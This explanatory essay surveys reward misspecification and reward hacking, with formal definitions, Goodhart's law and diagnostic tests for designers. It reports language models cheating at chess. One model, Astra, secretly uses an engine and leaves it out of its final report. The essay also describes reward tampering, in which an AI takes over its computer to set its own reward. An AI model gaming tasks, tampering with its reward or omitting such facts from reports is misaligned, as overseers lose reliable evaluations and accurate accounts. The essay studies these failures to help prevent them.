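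Not everyone would count these as failures. A researcher who uses a video game to test a learning algorithm may be pleased when the agent finds a loophole. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and AlphaGo's Move 37 on the same spectrum of unexpected solutions, and concede that there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. But they insist that the fault lies in the task specification, not the learning algorithm, which excludes an agent that rushes when a patient plan would have earned more reward.

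### Three kinds of flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards. The settings were simulated road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and the video game Riverraid. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

- *Misweighting:* the reward covers the right things but gets their importance wrong, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes.
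- *Ontological errors:* the reward uses the wrong quantity to stand for a concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope errors:* the reward measures too small an area or period, such as traffic speed only near a junction.

Five of the nine rewards led to agents that did badly by the true standard. These were one of the four misweighted rewards, three of the four with ontological errors, and the only one with a scope error. Pan and colleagues built the flaws by hand, so these fractions don't measure how often designers' own mistakes do harm.

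Larger networks made the problem worse. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but agents with larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, because the many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also the average commute time, since the stopped car never got anywhere. In four of the five harmful cases, the true result dropped suddenly once networks passed a certain size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given a designer little warning.

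A win-or-lose reward that ignores the neighbours' harvests is hard to place in this scheme. It looks like an extreme case of misweighting, because it gives harm a weight of zero. It also resembles a case that Pan and colleagues call an ontological error, in which the reward for managing an epidemic leaves out the political cost of restrictions. Their categories work better when a reward measures something badly than when it omits it entirely.

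### When can a higher score mean a worse result?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the written reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its return under the true one, meaning what the designer actually wants. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

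$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, the agent could raise its score by switching to a policy the designer likes less.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the reward includes only the attic, the pair of rewards is hackable, because the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. If the reward leaves out only the kitchen, the omission can create ties, but it never makes the robot prefer a worse choice of rooms. This suggests that a designer can safely leave out small things.

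That reassurance mostly disappears if the robot may also act at random. If it cleans the attic on nine days out of ten and otherwise does nothing, it averages 0.9 under both rewards. If it cleans only the kitchen, it gets 0 under the written reward and 1 under the true one, so the written reward favours the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose from all random policies, the written reward always ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round, unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even when only nearly optimal policies are considered.

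By this standard, every win-or-lose reward is hackable if its designer cares even slightly about something besides winning. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this strong conclusion follows from a strict definition. The theorem shows that there is a pair of policies the reward ranks in the wrong order, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse. The definition also counts harmless reversals. For example, a dishwashing robot could do enormous good by solving climate change and get no reward for it, but nobody expects it to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

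*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition. The written reward must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the written reward leads to less true reward than the reference policy earns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in its proofs.

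Whether an agent counts as hacking its reward depends on the reference policy. In the earlier example, one strategy wins 80% of games harmlessly, and another wins 80.1% but ruins 50 harvests. With a true penalty of 0.001 per harvest, the harmful strategy is worth only 0.751. If the reference is the harmless strategy, an agent that learns the harmful one is hacking its reward. If the reference is a harmless beginner who wins 60% of games, the same agent has improved on it and isn't hacking. But it still ruins 50 harvests to win 0.1 percentage points more games than the harmless strategy, which is a reason to choose a competent reference.

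### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. In reinforcement learning, this would mean that training on an imperfect reward improves the true result at first and later makes it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for this.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. If $\eta^\pi(s,a)$ is that frequency, the expected return is a weighted sum:

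$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A policy can be represented as a point that records how often it takes each action in each state, and the points for all possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners. Training moves the policy through this shape in roughly the direction that raises the written reward fastest. The true reward rises fastest in a different direction, and the angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards disagree.

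Suppose a robot has one hour and spends $x$ hours washing dishes and $y$ hours sweeping, so $x + y \le 1$. The written reward is $2x + y$, but the true value is $x + 2y$.

| Stage of training | Dishes | Sweeping | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| The hour is full | 40 min | 20 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 60 min | 0 min | 2 | 1 |

While the robot has time to spare, it does more of both jobs and both rewards rise. Once the hour is full, it can raise the written reward only by moving time from sweeping to dishes, which lowers the true reward. If the true value were $3x + 2y$, the two rewards would differ less, and the same change would raise both.

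Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments. These used small environments and randomly generated rewards, so the rate in real tasks could be higher or lower. They also proved that a designer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Stopping early this way prevented every drop in their tests but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

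The drop was slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, but its correlation with the discount factor γ was only 0.07. Lowering γ would therefore do little to prevent the effects of Goodhart's law, and it would make a rush more attractive.

A reader of the blog post introducing *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* objected that a reward usually fails in a different way, by tracking the goal only until someone finds a way to exploit it. When the British paid for dead snakes, for example, the bounty tracked what they wanted until people began to farm snakes. One of the researchers replied that the paper's measure, the angle between two rewards, gives all states and actions equal weight, so two rewards can seem close in familiar situations and still be far apart by this measure. That makes the angle hard to estimate in practice. The objection applies well to win-or-lose rewards, since winning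 and considerate play may go together until the agent discovers a harmful tactic that works.

### Leaving things out and paying for the wrong thing

An agent can get a reward for winning only by winning, and only once per game, so it can't earn more by going round in circles. But it can win by any means available, so a win-or-lose reward usually fails because it leaves out limits on how the agent may win. A dense reward more often fails because it is given for something that merely tends to accompany success, such as hitting blocks on a race track or raising the bottom of a Lego block.

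Both sparse and dense rewards can be misspecified, because sparsity is about how often rewards arrive, not what they are given for. A reward for passing tests is sparse, but it can also be earned with copied outputs. The reward for apples in Gathering is dense, but it doesn't count the rival's share.

Changing what is rewarded may not help if the agent can change the reward signal itself, a problem researchers call *reward tampering*. Krakovna and colleagues give the extreme example of an advanced AI system that takes over its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. A subtler example is a traffic system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that it can satisfy them more easily. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward could in principle penalize it if the description of the environment's state included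 its effects. In practice, the remedy is often to protect the signal, and a sparse reward needs that protection as much as a dense one.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose the enemy's base is in the north-east in every training game. An agent that learns to find the base and one that learns to march north-east win equally often, so both get the same reward on average. When the base moves, the second agent marches to the wrong corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The reward is correct both before and after the base moves, and the remedy is to vary the base's position during training.

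### Is "reward hacking" well defined?

The formal definitions of reward hacking compare a written reward with a true one, but people also use the term for any cheating by a finished model. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, separates two meanings. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, training reinforces behaviour that the developers didn't want to reward. In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task someone gave it in words. The two often coincide, as when training teaches a model to copy expected outputs and it keeps doing so for users. But a model rewarded for flattery can learn to flatter people without cheating on any task. Models can also cheat for reasons other than a faulty reward, such as a habit of persistence that they apply too widely.

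METR calls any cheating on a task "reward hacking". In a footnote quoted in the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR says that models aren't rewarded for their scores on its evaluations, and interprets their cheating as a habit learned in training. The essay's author replies that this is only one possible explanation.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often cheated without being prompted to, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work. The experiment measured the behavior of models that were already trained, so it can't establish which rewards, if any, taught them to cheat.

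A later experiment raised the question of whether the behaviour was cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an earlier test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions described an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and gave 1 point for a win and 0 for anything else. A strong chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

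Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the file, didn't use the engine in any of five games and lost them all. To find a shorter fix, Hoang tried 41 wordings and retested the five most promising ones ten times each. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. None of these wordings explicitly banned the engine. Hoang concludes that Astra may have read an ambiguous instruction differently from the experimenters rather than knowingly broken a rule.

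The results show that the wording mattered, but not what Astra took the original instruction to mean. Clearer wording could have corrected a misunderstanding, or it could have made a known rule harder to ignore. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking*, a small pilot from September 2026, weakly supports the second explanation. Astra used the engine in three out of ten games normally, and in none out of ten after a short agreement about honesty that didn't mention engines. If the agreement had no effect, all three cases would still fall in the first group about one time in ten.

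A commenter on Hoang's post raised a more practical objection. Hoang could try dozens of wordings to see which one worked, but someone who relies on a model needs to know beforehand that it will do what they mean. A model that needs unusually precise instructions is a problem for that person, whether or not its behaviour counts as hacking.

The main failures then compare as follows:

| Failure | Example | Who would call it reward hacking? |
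|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves something out | An agent ruins harvests in order to win | Skalse and colleagues; *Correlated Proxies* only if the result is worse than the reference policy's |
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | The CoastRunners boat circles | Nearly everyone |
| The checker accepts a bad answer | A program copies the expected outputs | Nearly everyone |
| The agent changes the reward signal | A system overwrites its own score | Skalse and colleagues; others treat tampering separately |
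| A finished model cheats on a task | Astra uses a chess engine | People who use the term for any cheating, such as METR |
| The learned goal fails in a new setting | An agent marches to the wrong corner | Nobody who follows the formal definitions |
| Training stops at a poor strategy | An undiscounted learner rushes although a patient plan wins more | Nobody who follows the formal definitions |
| Learners reach the worse equilibrium | Two hunters settle for hare | Nobody who follows the formal definitions |

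### Scoring the intended behaviour

A designer can find the cause of a failure without settling what to call it. Ng (2018) describes a test in *Machine Learning Yearning*. In his example, a program learns to land a helicopter with the engine off, but its landings are rougher than a human pilot's. The designer scores both landings under the written reward. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If the program's landing scores at least as high, the reward is at fault.

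The pilot only has to fly better than the program. In his lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng adds a check to make first. If the program flies well in simulation but badly in reality, the problem is the simulator. The same check helps reveal a learned goal that fails in new settings.

Sparse rewards often give different outcomes the same score. If a considerate win and a harmful win both score 1, no improvement in training will make the agent prefer the considerate one.

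With several agents, a designer also has to check whether the intended behaviour would be stable. If every agent would earn more by switching to it together, and none could then gain by switching back alone, the agents have reached the worse of two equilibria. If any agent could gain by switching back alone, the incentives need to change.

The test gives a different answer in each of three earlier cases:

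- **CoastRunners:** circling earned more than finishing the race, so the reward was at fault.
- **The first Generals.io agent:** it lost most of its games to a more patient version, which therefore scored higher under the same win-or-lose reward, so the training was at fault.
- **The Stag Hunt:** two stag hunters get 4 each instead of 3 and neither gains by leaving, so a better equilibrium existed and the learners missed it.

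The scores have to be calculated with the same objective the agent was trained on, including the discount factor and any penalty for taking time. At γ = 0.99, rushing scores higher than the patient plan, so the objective is the problem. At γ = 1, the patient plan scores higher, so if the agent still rushes, the problem is in training.

The comparison also has to use a competent version of the intended behaviour. The simulated wolf scored more by crashing into a rock than by chasing sheep badly, and comparing those two would wrongly indicate that the reward was at fault. Skilled hunting would have scored more than the crash, which indicates that the fault was in training.

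Small differences in win rate are hard to measure. A designer needs about 30 games with each policy to reliably separate win rates of 70% and 90%, but about 1.3 million to separate 80% from 80.1%, as in the example of the ruined harvests. With fewer games, the policies will look tied, which at least shows that the reward gives the agent little reason to avoid the harm.

A reward that passes the test once may fail it later. Early in training, a drifting boat would score less than one that finishes the race, so the designer would conclude that the training was at fault. Better training might then teach the boat to circle. The designer should repeat the test whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

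If the reward is at fault, the next step is to find out why its designer expected it to work. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) gives two common reasons: people hold false beliefs about what the agent can do, and they can't work out everything that follows from a reward. For example, someone who didn't know that the blocks on a race track reappear would have no reason to expect the agent to circle. A designer who corrects only the reward may carry the same false belief into the next version.

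### Further checks

**Training a stronger learner** can help identify the cause. If a larger network or longer training raises the score but makes the behaviour worse, the reward is probably at fault, as in the traffic simulation. If the behaviour improves, the weaker learner had probably not found the best strategy. This check requires a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as the number of attacks on bystanders, because the score rises in both cases.

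**Varying the discount factor**, γ, is best done by rescoring the existing policies before training new ones, because changing γ in training also changes how well an agent learns. If the rush no longer scores highest when γ rises, discounting explains at least part of the preference for it. But a higher γ doesn't always make an agent more cooperative; in Gathering and Wolfpack, agents with a higher γ defected more often.

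To find the cause, a designer can first train the agent to imitate demonstrations of the intended behaviour, then continue training with the original reward. If the agent keeps the behaviour and improves on it, the earlier agent probably just never found it. If the agent abandons the behaviour while its score rises, the reward favours something else. If the score stays flat or falls instead, this suggests that training is losing good strategies, which DeepMind tried to prevent in AlphaStar by penalising the agent for straying from human play.

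The designer can **train an opponent to exploit the policy** by freezing the agent and training a new one only to beat it, much like AlphaStar's main exploiters. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. An exploiter that wins 90% of games therefore shows that the agent could play much better under the reward it already has. If the exploiter fails, the agent may be strong, or the exploiter may have had too little training.

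**Episode length can help identify the cause.** If episodes get shorter as the score rises, the agent may be rushing, though a skilled agent may also win faster. Episodes that run to the time limit while the score keeps rising suggest a loop. Losses that last much longer than wins suggest that the agent is putting off defeat, although OpenAI explained OpenAI Five's long early losses differently.
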